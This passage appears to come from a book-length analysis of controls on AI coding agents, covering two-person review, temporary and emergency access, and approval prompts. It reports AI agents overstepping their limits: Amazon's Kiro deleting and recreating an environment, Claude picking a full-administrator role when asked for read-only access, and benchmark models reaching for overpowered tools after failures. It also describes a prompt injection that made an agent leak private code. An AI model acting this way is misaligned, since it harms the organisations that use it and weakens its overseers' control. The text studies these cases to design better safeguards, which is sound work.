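Other data support this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures that Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes, while review time rose 91 per cent and the average change grew by 154 per cent. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research showing that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in large changes and miss more when they are short of time. LinearB, which sells tools for managing this work, reports in *AI in software development*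 that agents' changes wait 17.6 hours for review, compared with 3.4 hours for unassisted ones.

Meta responded by letting software approve changes that it rates as low-risk. Adams and colleagues describe a model that scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. In one example setting, the model flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that go on to cause incidents. Because it would miss the other 40 per cent, a change must also pass fixed rules and a review by a language model. Approved changes from automated sources then wait for a set period, during which a person can reject them.

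By May 2026, this system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000. Meta's engineers reversed the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and incidents were a fiftieth as common. These ratios suggest that Meta can identify a large group of changes where human review would achieve little. They don't show that automated review works as well as a person, because the system selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway.

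Meta excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting, from this treatment and sends it to human reviewers whatever its risk score. A request to let the coding agent correct invoices raises similar concerns, even though each correction is small and easy to describe. Reviewing the request also takes far less time than reviewing every correction would, because the billing manager reviews the permission once and the agent may then use it thousands of times.

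## Requiring a second person

If the billing manager approves the coding agent's request and misses something, the agent can repeat the mistake thousands of times. Many organisations guard against such failures with the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to agree before an action can happen. An engineer who asks and a manager who approves already satisfy this rule. Some organisations go further and require two reviewers besides the person asking, as Amazon reportedly did for its most important retail systems in March 2026.

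Requiring a second person to approve an agent's new permissions can stop a dishonest colleague or catch an honest mistake. The case for using it against dishonesty is much stronger, but most companies that restrict what their agents can do are worried about mistakes.

### From missile crews to databases

During the Cold War, the US armed forces adopted the two-person rule so that nobody could reach or launch a nuclear weapon alone. It requires at least two authorised people, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule doesn't bind the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Similarly, requiring two approvals to delete a database gives no protection against an administrator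 who can turn the requirement off.

Computer security adopted the idea as "dual authorisation". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards better known as SP 800-53. An organisation lists the commands it considers dangerous, and its systems run them only after two authorised people approve. Other entries require the same approval for changing system components and deleting backups.

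NIST treats dual authorisation as optional, leaving it out of all the sets of controls it recommends as a starting point, including the set for systems where a failure would be most serious. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety depends on an immediate response.

Google calls its version multi-party authorisation. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), Heather Adkins, Betsy Beyer and colleagues explain that it can apply to broad access, such as joining a group that may enter production systems, or to one specific command. A specific command gives the approver more information to judge. For the coding agent, the approver can check "set the total on invoice 4471 to £310" against the order, but can't tell from "may write to the invoice table" what the agent will do later. However, the company can't ask two people about every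 invoice without losing most of the time the agent saves.

### Dishonesty and error

A second person helps protect against a dishonest insider even before she examines anything, because the insider has to recruit her, deceive her or steal her credentials, and each attempt risks exposure. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied many secret documents from the US National Security Agency. The agency's response included a two-person rule for system administrators.

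The main threat to this defence is collusion, which is why NIST suggests rotating who does the approving. An attacker may also get past it without collusion. Adkins and colleagues note that all of Google's approvers might use the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into another and approve their own request. For sensitive actions, they describe requiring a further approval from a separate platform, such as a phone.

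An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions resembles a dishonest insider, and requiring a second person's approval works against it as long as the agent cannot supply that approval itself. It could do so if it inherited an engineer's credentials and the system counted accounts instead of people. An engineer could also direct an agent to write a change and then approve it herself as though she were an independent reviewer. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it addressed this by barring the developer who assigns a task from giving the required approval for the result.

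A second person protects against error, however, only if she notices something the first person missed. Deterrence doesn't help, because nobody meant to do harm. NIST's entry on system changes reflects this difference by expecting both people to have the skill to tell whether a change is correct. A company can choose almost any trustworthy colleague to guard against insiders, but to catch mistakes it needs someone who understands the consequences and has time to think about them.

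### A two-person rule in European law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is meant to prevent action against the wrong person after a false match.

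The Act originally scheduled this requirement to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which exempts some of the uses where a false match would do the most harm. The Act's explanatory recitals add that the two people may include the system's operator and that automatically logging their separate verifications could be enough. Such a log can show that two people each recorded a verification, but not whether the second would have objected if the first had been wrong.

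Article 14(5) would not require a second person for the coding agent, because correcting invoices does not involve identifying anyone from a distance. It is still a useful precedent for companies drafting their own rule, because it requires two competent people to check separately.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Let q be the probability that a reviewer misses a danger. If two reviewers' misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability q². In practice their misses tend to coincide. The correlation r measures how strongly, from 0 when the misses are unrelated to 1 when both reviewers always miss the same dangers. If both have the same q, then

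P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q).

The second term comes from scoring each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of that score is q(1 − q). Multiplying it by the correlation gives the covariance, which is the extra probability that both reviewers miss. Either reviewer can stop a request by refusing it, so the pair's catch rate is one minus the total probability that both miss.

Suppose a reviewer misses a danger with probability q = 0.864, a figure from research on approval prompts. One reviewer then catches about 14 per cent of dangers. Two independent reviewers both miss a danger with probability 0.746, so together they catch about 25 per cent. If their misses are correlated, with r = 0.5, that probability rises to 0.805 and the pair catches about 19 per cent. A reviewer who considers a grant at her desk should do better than someone interrupted by a prompt, so the table includes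 lower miss rates.

| Each reviewer misses | One reviewer catches | Two independent reviewers catch | Two reviewers with r = 0.5 catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% | 14% | 25% | 19% |
| 40% | 60% | 84% | 72% |
| 20% | 80% | 96% | 88% |

A company with inattentive reviewers gains more by improving one of them than by adding another. If more time and a clearer request cut one reviewer's miss rate from 86.4 per cent to 40, she alone would catch 60 per cent of dangers, more than twice as many as two independent reviewers who each miss 86.4 per cent. The company would need 16 of those inattentive reviewers, all working independently, to catch 90 per cent.

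Even that assumes each additional reviewer could see the danger. Reviewers' results can be correlated because the information they all receive does not reveal some dangers. For example, r would be 0.5 if 76 per cent of dangers were undetectable from the request form and each reviewer independently caught 57 per cent of the rest. Each would then catch 14 per cent overall, and a pair would catch 19 per cent, as in the table, but no number of reviewers could catch more than 24 per cent. If the form omits the billing system's six o'clock emails, a third engineer will not learn of them by reading it.

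The formula also assumes that reviewers try equally hard whether or not someone else is checking. If a reviewer would miss 40 per cent of dangers when working alone, but she and a colleague each try less hard when paired and miss more than about 63 per cent, the pair will catch fewer dangers than she would alone, even if their misses are independent.

Adding a reviewer also increases wrong refusals. If each reviewer independently refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests, a pair refuses nearly 10 per cent. Engineers whose requests are refused have to argue their case again or find another way to do the work.

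### What happens when two nurses check

Hospitals have used double-checks for much longer than companies have used them for AI agents. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a child receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the medical records to identify errors.

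The hospital's policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| How nurses carried out the required check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| After the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses nearly always complied, but they almost never checked independently. The second nurse typically heard the expected answer before looking. In the formula's terms, the hospital had added a second person but left r high.

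Among these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, which is consistent with a moderate benefit or a small harm. Thirty-six independent checks are also too few to judge how well independent checking works.

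For the other 1,577 doses, a double-check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those 416 doses, and the errors tended to be less serious. People may check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a check is needed, or careful nurses may both make fewer errors and ask for more checks. Because the study was observational, it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

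Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. If a company that once made 100 changes now makes 310, checking them all at that rate would take 33 hours of a second person's time. Code also usually takes longer to understand than a dose.

A small experiment had more favourable results. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking in simulated emergencies with planted errors. Double checking raised detection of a wrong dose from 9 per cent to 33 per cent, and of a wrong vial from 54 per cent to 100 per cent. If the two nurses had checked independently, the expected rates would have been about 17 per cent for the dose and 79 per cent for the vial. The groups were too small for this difference to be strong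 evidence, but two people who talk a problem through may notice things that neither would have noticed alone. The nurses in the simulation also did not have to repeat the check dozens of times a day for years.

The closest evidence on reviewing an agent's work comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flights, with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid didn't report, and as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Both members of a crew could rely on the same aid, so a second person did not provide an independent source of information.

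### Making the second check independent

Two reviewers of the coding agent's request could easily repeat the crews' mistake if they both rely on the agent's summary. At least one of them should work from the database's own record of the rehearsals. That reviewer can then find the agent's two foreign-currency errors even if the summary omits them.

The company can also hide each verdict until both reviewers have answered, so that neither gets the hint that the second nurse usually received. If they disagree, they should talk, since a discussion can bring out facts that neither wrote down. Dividing the questions between an engineer and the billing manager reduces overlap further. Each danger may then have only one competent reviewer, so the company covers more dangers instead of checking the same ones twice. If both can recognise a danger, such as an untested backup, the company has a second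 chance to catch it.

Rank can undermine independence as well. A junior engineer may find it hard to refuse a request that her director has already approved, so the more junior reviewer should answer first or without knowing the director's view.

These precautions take time, so a company should use them where a missed danger would do the most harm. Deleting the production database's backups is a good candidate because staff rarely need to do it, the loss could be permanent, and the second person may also stop a malicious insider. A company has little reason to use them for correcting the total on an unsent invoice, which it can easily reverse.

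### Amazon and the Kiro agent, December 2025

Amazon has twice used second reviewers in response to outages that involved AI tools, though it disputes much of the press coverage of both.

The first outage hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that it lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a system. Its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and that the outages involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable".

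In a public reply in February 2026, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error in configuring a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

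Amazon also disputed the *Financial Times*'s report that AI tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages, calling the claim of a second one "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside the AWS business.

The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible, since the agent could have chosen to delete the environment and succeeded only because its role allowed it. It is fair to call the permission a user error, but doing so plays down a difference between an agent and an ordinary tool. A person using an ordinary tool has to decide to delete the environment, while an agent can make that decision itself, so an overly broad role is more dangerous when given to an agent.

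Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", among other safeguards. This could have prevented the interruption if a colleague had inspected the role and noticed it was too broad. It would have helped less if the colleague had only confirmed that the engineer had a good reason for access, because Kiro formed its plan later. To catch the plan, someone would have had to review the deletion before it ran.

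The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon had been laying off by the thousands. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Many of those who left in October were middle managers, so we can't tell from the cuts how many qualified reviewers the company lost, but having fewer employees makes the extra work the new rule requires harder to absorb.

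### Ninety days of "controlled friction", March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, reported that the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI assistant Q had helped trigger it. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, and Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders. According to the documents, that outage happened because someone deployed a production change without using the formal documentation and approval process.

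Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's retail site, told staff that the company would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most important parts of the retail experience. The reported measures were to last 90 days and cover about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Before changing code, engineers had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an internal documentation and approval tool, and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. NDTV reports that Treadwell also promised more durable safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents.

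The *Financial Times* reported a different rule, under which Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) reports that Amazon denied it. The company also published a correction of the wider coverage.

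| Point in dispute | Press accounts of internal documents | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | "GenAI-assisted changes" were one factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One of the incidents reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Cause of the AI-related incident | Q contributed to the 2 March disruption | An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki |
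| Senior sign-off | Required for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No such requirement |
| The meeting about the outages | A mandatory "deep dive" | A routine weekly operations review |

Roytburg, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that an early version of the document prepared for the meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before staff met. The newspaper saw both versions. The deletion might have been an attempt to hide an embarrassing cause or to correct a draft that overstated it, and the two versions alone aren't enough to tell which.

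In its correction, Amazon rejected as false the claim that it had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". This is consistent with the 90-day measures if they applied to every change on the 335 systems, whether or not AI was involved, because engineers who used AI would then have faced the same extra approvals as everyone else. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* presents the correction and the measures side by side. The evidence therefore supports a temporary two-reviewer rule for critical systems, but not a general rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted work.

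A rule based on which system is being changed is also easier to enforce than one based on which tool the engineer used. Amazon knows which systems handle orders, but it may not be able to tell whether an engineer took a line of code, or just an idea, from an assistant. In the incident Amazon does link to AI, the assistant gave advice, so a rule about AI-written code would not have covered it.

It is less clear whether two reviewers would have prevented the outages. A reviewer who knew that the wiki was out of date might have stopped the engineer who relied on it, but two reviewers who consulted the same wiki would probably have agreed with the bad advice. On 5 March the change never went through the formal process, so adding reviewers to that process would have made no difference unless the deployment system also refused unapproved changes. By the reported figures, the 5 March outage accounted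 for about 98 per cent of the orders lost on the two days.

### After the ninety days

The 90 days, counted from the staff meeting on 10 March, ended around 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it let the two-reviewer rule lapse, extended it or replaced it with the promised safeguards, or whether outages became rarer.

While the rule was supposed to be in force, the retail division was also trying to produce more code. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarises another *Business Insider* report that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of these teams to adopt AI-based practices, was pushing some to triple their output, and expected at least 25 to increase it tenfold that year. If a team triples its changes and moves from one reviewer per change to two, it needs six times as many reviews. Unless reviewing hours also grow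 sixfold, each review has to get shorter, which raises q and may cancel the benefit of the second person.

The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said in June that people are "not terribly consistent" and that keeping a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He was speaking about AI oversight in general, not about the retail division's 90 days.

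By October, Amazon's senior engineers were urging colleagues to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. Their memo, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, says that engineers should be judged by long-term outcomes. It calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews deeply flawed, though it also says they have so far tracked the outcomes that matter. If managers reward the number of reviews, a reviewer gains more from approving ten changes quickly than from spending an afternoon on one she ends up refusing.

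Even if outages on the 335 systems fell after March, the two-reviewer rule may not have been the cause. Amazon imposed it after an unusually bad week, and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. A fairer test would have introduced the rule on half of the systems first, then compared outages and delayed changes between the two halves.

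## Temporary and emergency access

A second reviewer makes a company less likely to approve a dangerous grant, and an end date limits how long the grant can do harm if the reviewers approve it anyway. Temporary elevation is extra permission that an agent holds for one task or period and then loses. It begins with a request that somebody can refuse. Security specialists also call it privilege escalation, though they use that term more often for an attack in which an intruder gains rights that nobody gave them.

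Suppose a faulty import has swapped the town and postcode on 340 customers' records in the production database, and the courier is returning their parcels. The coding agent has permission to correct totals on unsent invoices, but not to read or change addresses. The repair should take about half an hour, and nobody expects the agent to need access to addresses again.

### One elevation, from request to expiry

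The company first needs to give the agent its own account, which no person or other program uses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent security, argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The database can then apply different rules to the agent and to the engineer who runs it, and anyone reading the log can tell them apart.

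Next, the agent or the engineer asks for a named permission and gives a reason. Addresses are private data, so this request belongs in the reviewed tier and goes to the manager responsible for customer records.

| Part of the request | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | The coding agent, working for a named engineer |
| Permission | Read and update the "town" and "postcode" columns |
| Scope | 340 listed customer records, one update each |
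| Reason | Tuesday's import swapped the two columns, and parcels are coming back |
| Time | 14:10 to 14:50 |
| Reversal | The database keeps the old values for 90 days |

Once the manager approves, a separate service that the agent cannot alter issues a short-lived credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that the database accepts as proof of permission. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. NIST therefore favours tokens that cover a narrow set of actions and work with only one service. It also points to protocols that require the holder to prove possession of a secret key, so that a thief cannot use a copied token without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

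The database logs every update under the agent's identity, together with the request number. At 14:50 it stops accepting the token. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, make the issuing service responsible for this step, so access ends whether or not the agent cooperates. They also note that withdrawal takes time to spread, because some systems store tokens and finish requests already under way. If the permission lapses halfway through the repair, some customers will have correct addresses and others won't, so the agent should work in batches that the database applies completely or not at all.

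An agent can retain what it has read after its permission expires. At 16:00 the 340 addresses may still be in its working text, and an agent with an email tool could send them to somebody. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat a session as exposed to private data until the software discards everything the agent has read, even if the permission ended hours earlier. The company can get the same protection by closing the agent's session when the elevation ends.

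A short window helps most against stolen credentials. Forty minutes is about a thousandth of a 30-day month, so a thief who took over the agent's account at a random moment would almost never find the address permission active. But an instruction that an attacker hides in a customer record reaches the agent while it is reading those records, which is when it has access. The window also does little to limit the agent's own mistakes, since an agent that runs a command every two seconds can run 1,200 in 40 minutes. The limit of one update per listed record does more to contain such mistakes.

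### Running on an engineer's standing access

The engineer could still bypass the process by running the agent under her own account. The agent would then have all her permissions, including those unrelated to the task, and the company could not revoke the agent's access without revoking hers. NIST calls this arrangement common and convenient, but warns that it lets the agent impersonate the user.

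Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, where many companies keep their code. An agent summarising the open issues in one project needs two read-only tools. If its user connects it with an older type of access token, it gets about 40 tools that work in every project the user can reach, and 16 of them can make changes. An attacker reportedly exploited this kind of excess access by placing an instruction in a public project that led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. A newer type of token, limited to reading the one project, would have prevented the attack, but it would also have blocked the user's next task if that involved writing code.

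There appears to be no independent count of how much access deployed agents hold but never use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Neither figure is specific to agents. *SkillScope* (2026), an academic study of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people publish to teach agents a task, found over-privileged behaviour in thousands of them, including 2,211 in the "tools" category, mostly because of their plain-language instructions. A company can measure its own agents' unused access by comparing each agent's permissions with its log.

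NIST has spent 2026 working on how to do this better, and its questions show that the subject is unsettled. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) asked how to keep an agent's access to the minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an August post based partly on those comments. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in late October. NIST plans to finish with a practice guide that includes worked examples built from commercial products.

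### Who may ask

Allowing the agent, and not only the engineer, to request elevated access lets it name the permission it needs when it needs it. Otherwise, the agent has to stop whenever it meets something the engineer did not foresee.

A form that asks for a justification might make an engineer reconsider a request, but it won't deter an agent, which can write forty plausible justifications in a few minutes. Only the approver is then left to stop unnecessary requests. NIST compares the resulting approval fatigue to a known attack in which an intruder sends login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve".

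The agent's stated reason may also be unreliable. If a hidden instruction has led it to request customers' addresses, the same instruction can include a convincing explanation. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the issuing service write the explanation itself from facts it holds, such as the assigned task, the permissions requested and the kinds of data the session has touched. The manager would then see that an agent assigned to fix invoices was asking for addresses.

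### How narrow the permission should be

A request for narrow access can lead an agent to choose overly broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude instead chose a role with full administrative control over the entire cloud account. An automated reviewer, a model that checks an agent's actions and can block them, caught the mismatch before the role took effect.

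The person's request was appropriate, and a manager who saw only the words "read-only billing access" could reasonably have approved it. The danger was in the role that Claude chose afterwards. An approver therefore needs to see the exact permissions that the system will issue. It is safer still if the issuing service, rather than the agent, selects the role based on the approved request.

The mistake could have done harm only if Claude was using an account that could grant administrative control, the kind of power that agents are denied under the withheld tier. Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude chose the role. It reports the mistake in an article promoting the reviewer that caught it, so the case is evidence that such mistakes can happen, but not of how often they do.

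Tests suggest that some models often choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools in situations where a less powerful tool was enough. According to Parkinson and colleagues' summary, six of the eleven chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Many of the models switched to more powerful tools after repeated failures, when they could have tried another limited one. Newer models may behave differently, but a company should expect its agent to ask for the most access when a task is going badly.

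*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, identifies a cause of overly broad access. When a request covers several items, models tend to choose a tool that reaches everything, even though they could use a single-item tool repeatedly. In the address repair, an agent that has to fix 340 records may therefore ask for write access to the whole customer table. The manager can refuse without delaying the repair, because the engineer already has a list of the affected records.

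### Charging the agent for access

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging the agent itself for the permissions it holds. The idea goes back at least to 2004, when the JASON advisory group suggested that US intelligence agencies measure risk in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. Later designs gave staff a budget of these tokens, but researchers worried that people would find the decisions tiresome or use up leftover tokens before they expired. An agent doesn't tire of such decisions, but it also doesn't fear an audit, so the system has to cut off access when the budget runs out.

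In one design, the owner gives an agent a small permanent set of permissions and a wider set it can borrow from. Each minute of borrowed access uses units from the agent's budget. Reading might use 1 unit, writing 3 and administering 9. The rate rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. The agent can't get the full combination, however many units it has. It sees the rates when it plans, and it can return a permission early to save units.

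A short simulation illustrates the scheme. An agent repairing a failing software build first borrows permission to read, adds permission to write six minutes later, and returns both after another six minutes, at a total cost of 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240. In a second case, the agent follows a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. It opens eight private projects before the next becomes too expensive, and the owner then receives one combined request for 22 more.

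In this second case, the budget still allowed the agent to read eight private projects. The fixed ban on the forbidden combination, not the budget, stopped it from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to show how the design behaves, and they have not yet tested whether agents respond to the prices. They acknowledge that agents might ignore the prices, or save units by leaving the job unfinished. Until someone runs that test, a company has better grounds for adopting the expiry times and fixed bans than for adopting the prices.

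### How long it lasts, and whether renewal should be easier

Under the same proposal, more powerful permissions expire sooner. In its example, an agent may keep read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20, and the formula would allow administrative access for less than seven. The ordering is sensible, but the figures are arbitrary. The company could instead base the limit on a timed rehearsal. If the address repair took 26 minutes on the test database, a 40-minute limit would leave room for delay. A 20-minute limit would force the engineer to make a second request and encourage them to ask for two hours next time.

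Renewal can be easier than the first grant, depending on what is being renewed. Suppose the database runs slowly and the agent has repaired only 300 records by 14:50. The manager has already judged this permission, and another full review would take time without giving her anything new to consider. She could reasonably grant 15 more minutes with one click, provided the scope is unchanged and there are no errors in the log.

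But suppose the import fails every Tuesday, and the engineer renews the request each time. After a year, the manager has approved 52 short elevations, and the agent has effectively had standing access that nobody reviewed as standing access. People who tire of repeated approvals also have an incentive to make them permanent. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a lasting rule to let some commands through.

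Parkinson and colleagues propose raising the price of repeated requests. With their example settings, each earlier request adds up to a quarter to the price of the next one, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes. This would slow an agent that asks in a loop but not affect the weekly request, because the surcharge would have disappeared long before the following Tuesday.

For slower patterns, they rely on an audit. If an agent borrows the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the system prompts the owner to consider making it permanent. It also proposes removing permanent permissions the agent no longer uses. They point out that frequent use is evidence that the agent needs a permission, not that holding it permanently is safe. The company could apply a simpler version by allowing one easy extension per task and sending the third similar request in a month for a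 full review. In this case, the reviewer would probably tell the engineers to fix the import.

### Emergency access

Temporary elevation still depends on someone being available to approve it. At three in the morning, the agent might discover that a faulty program is overwriting customers' orders while the only manager who can approve its request is asleep. Emergency access gives the agent a fast way around normal approval, and the company records and reviews each use afterwards. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm.

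Emergency access moves the friction from before the action to after it. The person who uses it gets access within a minute but has to explain the decision in a review the next day. This deters misuse only if the review takes place.

The company should let only a person, not the agent, open the emergency route. Otherwise, an agent that tends to reach for more powerful tools after a setback might try the emergency route when a manager refuses its request. The engineer on call could open it for 15 minutes, with an automatic alert to her manager. She could also limit it to actions that stop harm, such as halting a runaway program. Restoring orders that the program overwrote is riskier and can usually wait for a normal review in the morning.

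### How the exception becomes the normal route

Hospitals have the longest record of emergency access, and it is discouraging. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records. The system limited staff access by role but let staff override the limits when they needed to see more. They did this so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Røstad and Edsberg concluded overrides were no longer exceptions. The logs were also too large to audit for misuse.

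*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 per cent of users had authorised themselves to open patients' records. They had opened about half of 100,000 records this way.

The problem persisted after a Norwegian hospital trust adopted a newer system that linked access to decisions about a patient's care. For the master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, Hystad (2014) questioned panels of staff and system administrators at the trust and drew reports from its records database. Staff still had to use the exceptions extensively to keep patients safe, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted.

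None of this shows that the staff were snooping. A nurse helping on another ward may have to override the limit because her work requires a record that her role does not cover. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that normal access should follow the way care is actually given, which is often unpredictable. The people Hystad consulted wanted this too, along with more training and exceptions that were easier to use. A hospital that only made overrides harder might have protected privacy but harmed patients.

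A company can be stricter because most delays do less harm. Hystad, drawing on Røstad, notes that most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, while health care allows it. Returned parcels are a nuisance, but the customers can wait a few hours for someone to approve the repair. Still, a company's exceptions could weaken in the same way as the hospital's. If normal approval takes a day and emergency approval takes a minute, engineers will be tempted to use the emergency route for ordinary work.

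When engineers overuse the emergency route, reviewers can't check most of the cases. Suppose a company has two real emergencies a month and each takes half an hour to review, for a total of one hour. If engineers start using the route 200 times a month, full review would take 100 hours. A reviewer with five hours to spare can read only ten cases. If one of the 200 is misuse and she picks cases at random, she has a one-in-twenty chance of finding it. Engineers soon learn that they are unlikely to be questioned, and the route then has almost no friction before or after the action.

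When emergency use rises, the company should first look for a fault in its normal process. The reviewer can sort a month's cases by the permission engineers needed. If 150 of the 200 cases were for the same address table, the company could add a quick approval for that table during working hours, or assign a second approver, and keep the emergency route for the nights when it is needed.

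## Asking a person to approve each action

The manager who lends the coding agent access to 340 addresses decides before the agent has chosen its steps. With an approval prompt, a person decides when the agent is about to act, so they can judge a specific action instead of guessing what a permission might lead to. This should make approval prompts the most precise control a company can build, but people approve nearly all of them. In the largest experiment so far, they approved most of the dangerous ones too.

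### How approval prompts work

Claude Code's Manual mode is a simple version of this approach. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, the software stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Besides allowing the command once or always, the user may be able to choose "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and leaves most later decisions to an automated reviewer.

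Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the user's computer enforces. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It has to ask only to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed a decision.

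*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 pause for approval. The paper also covered research prototypes.

| Design choice | What the designs do |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command, a batch of related actions, a whole plan, a set of file changes, or a wider permission |
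| When the agent pauses | Before every action, at the edge of a sandbox, above a risk threshold, when a command matches a listed pattern, or when the agent is unsure |
| Possible answers | Allow or deny, remember the answer, edit the action first, or send comments |
| What the screen shows | A bare "Allow this action?", the raw command, the command with its risk, the changed lines, or a summary of the plan |

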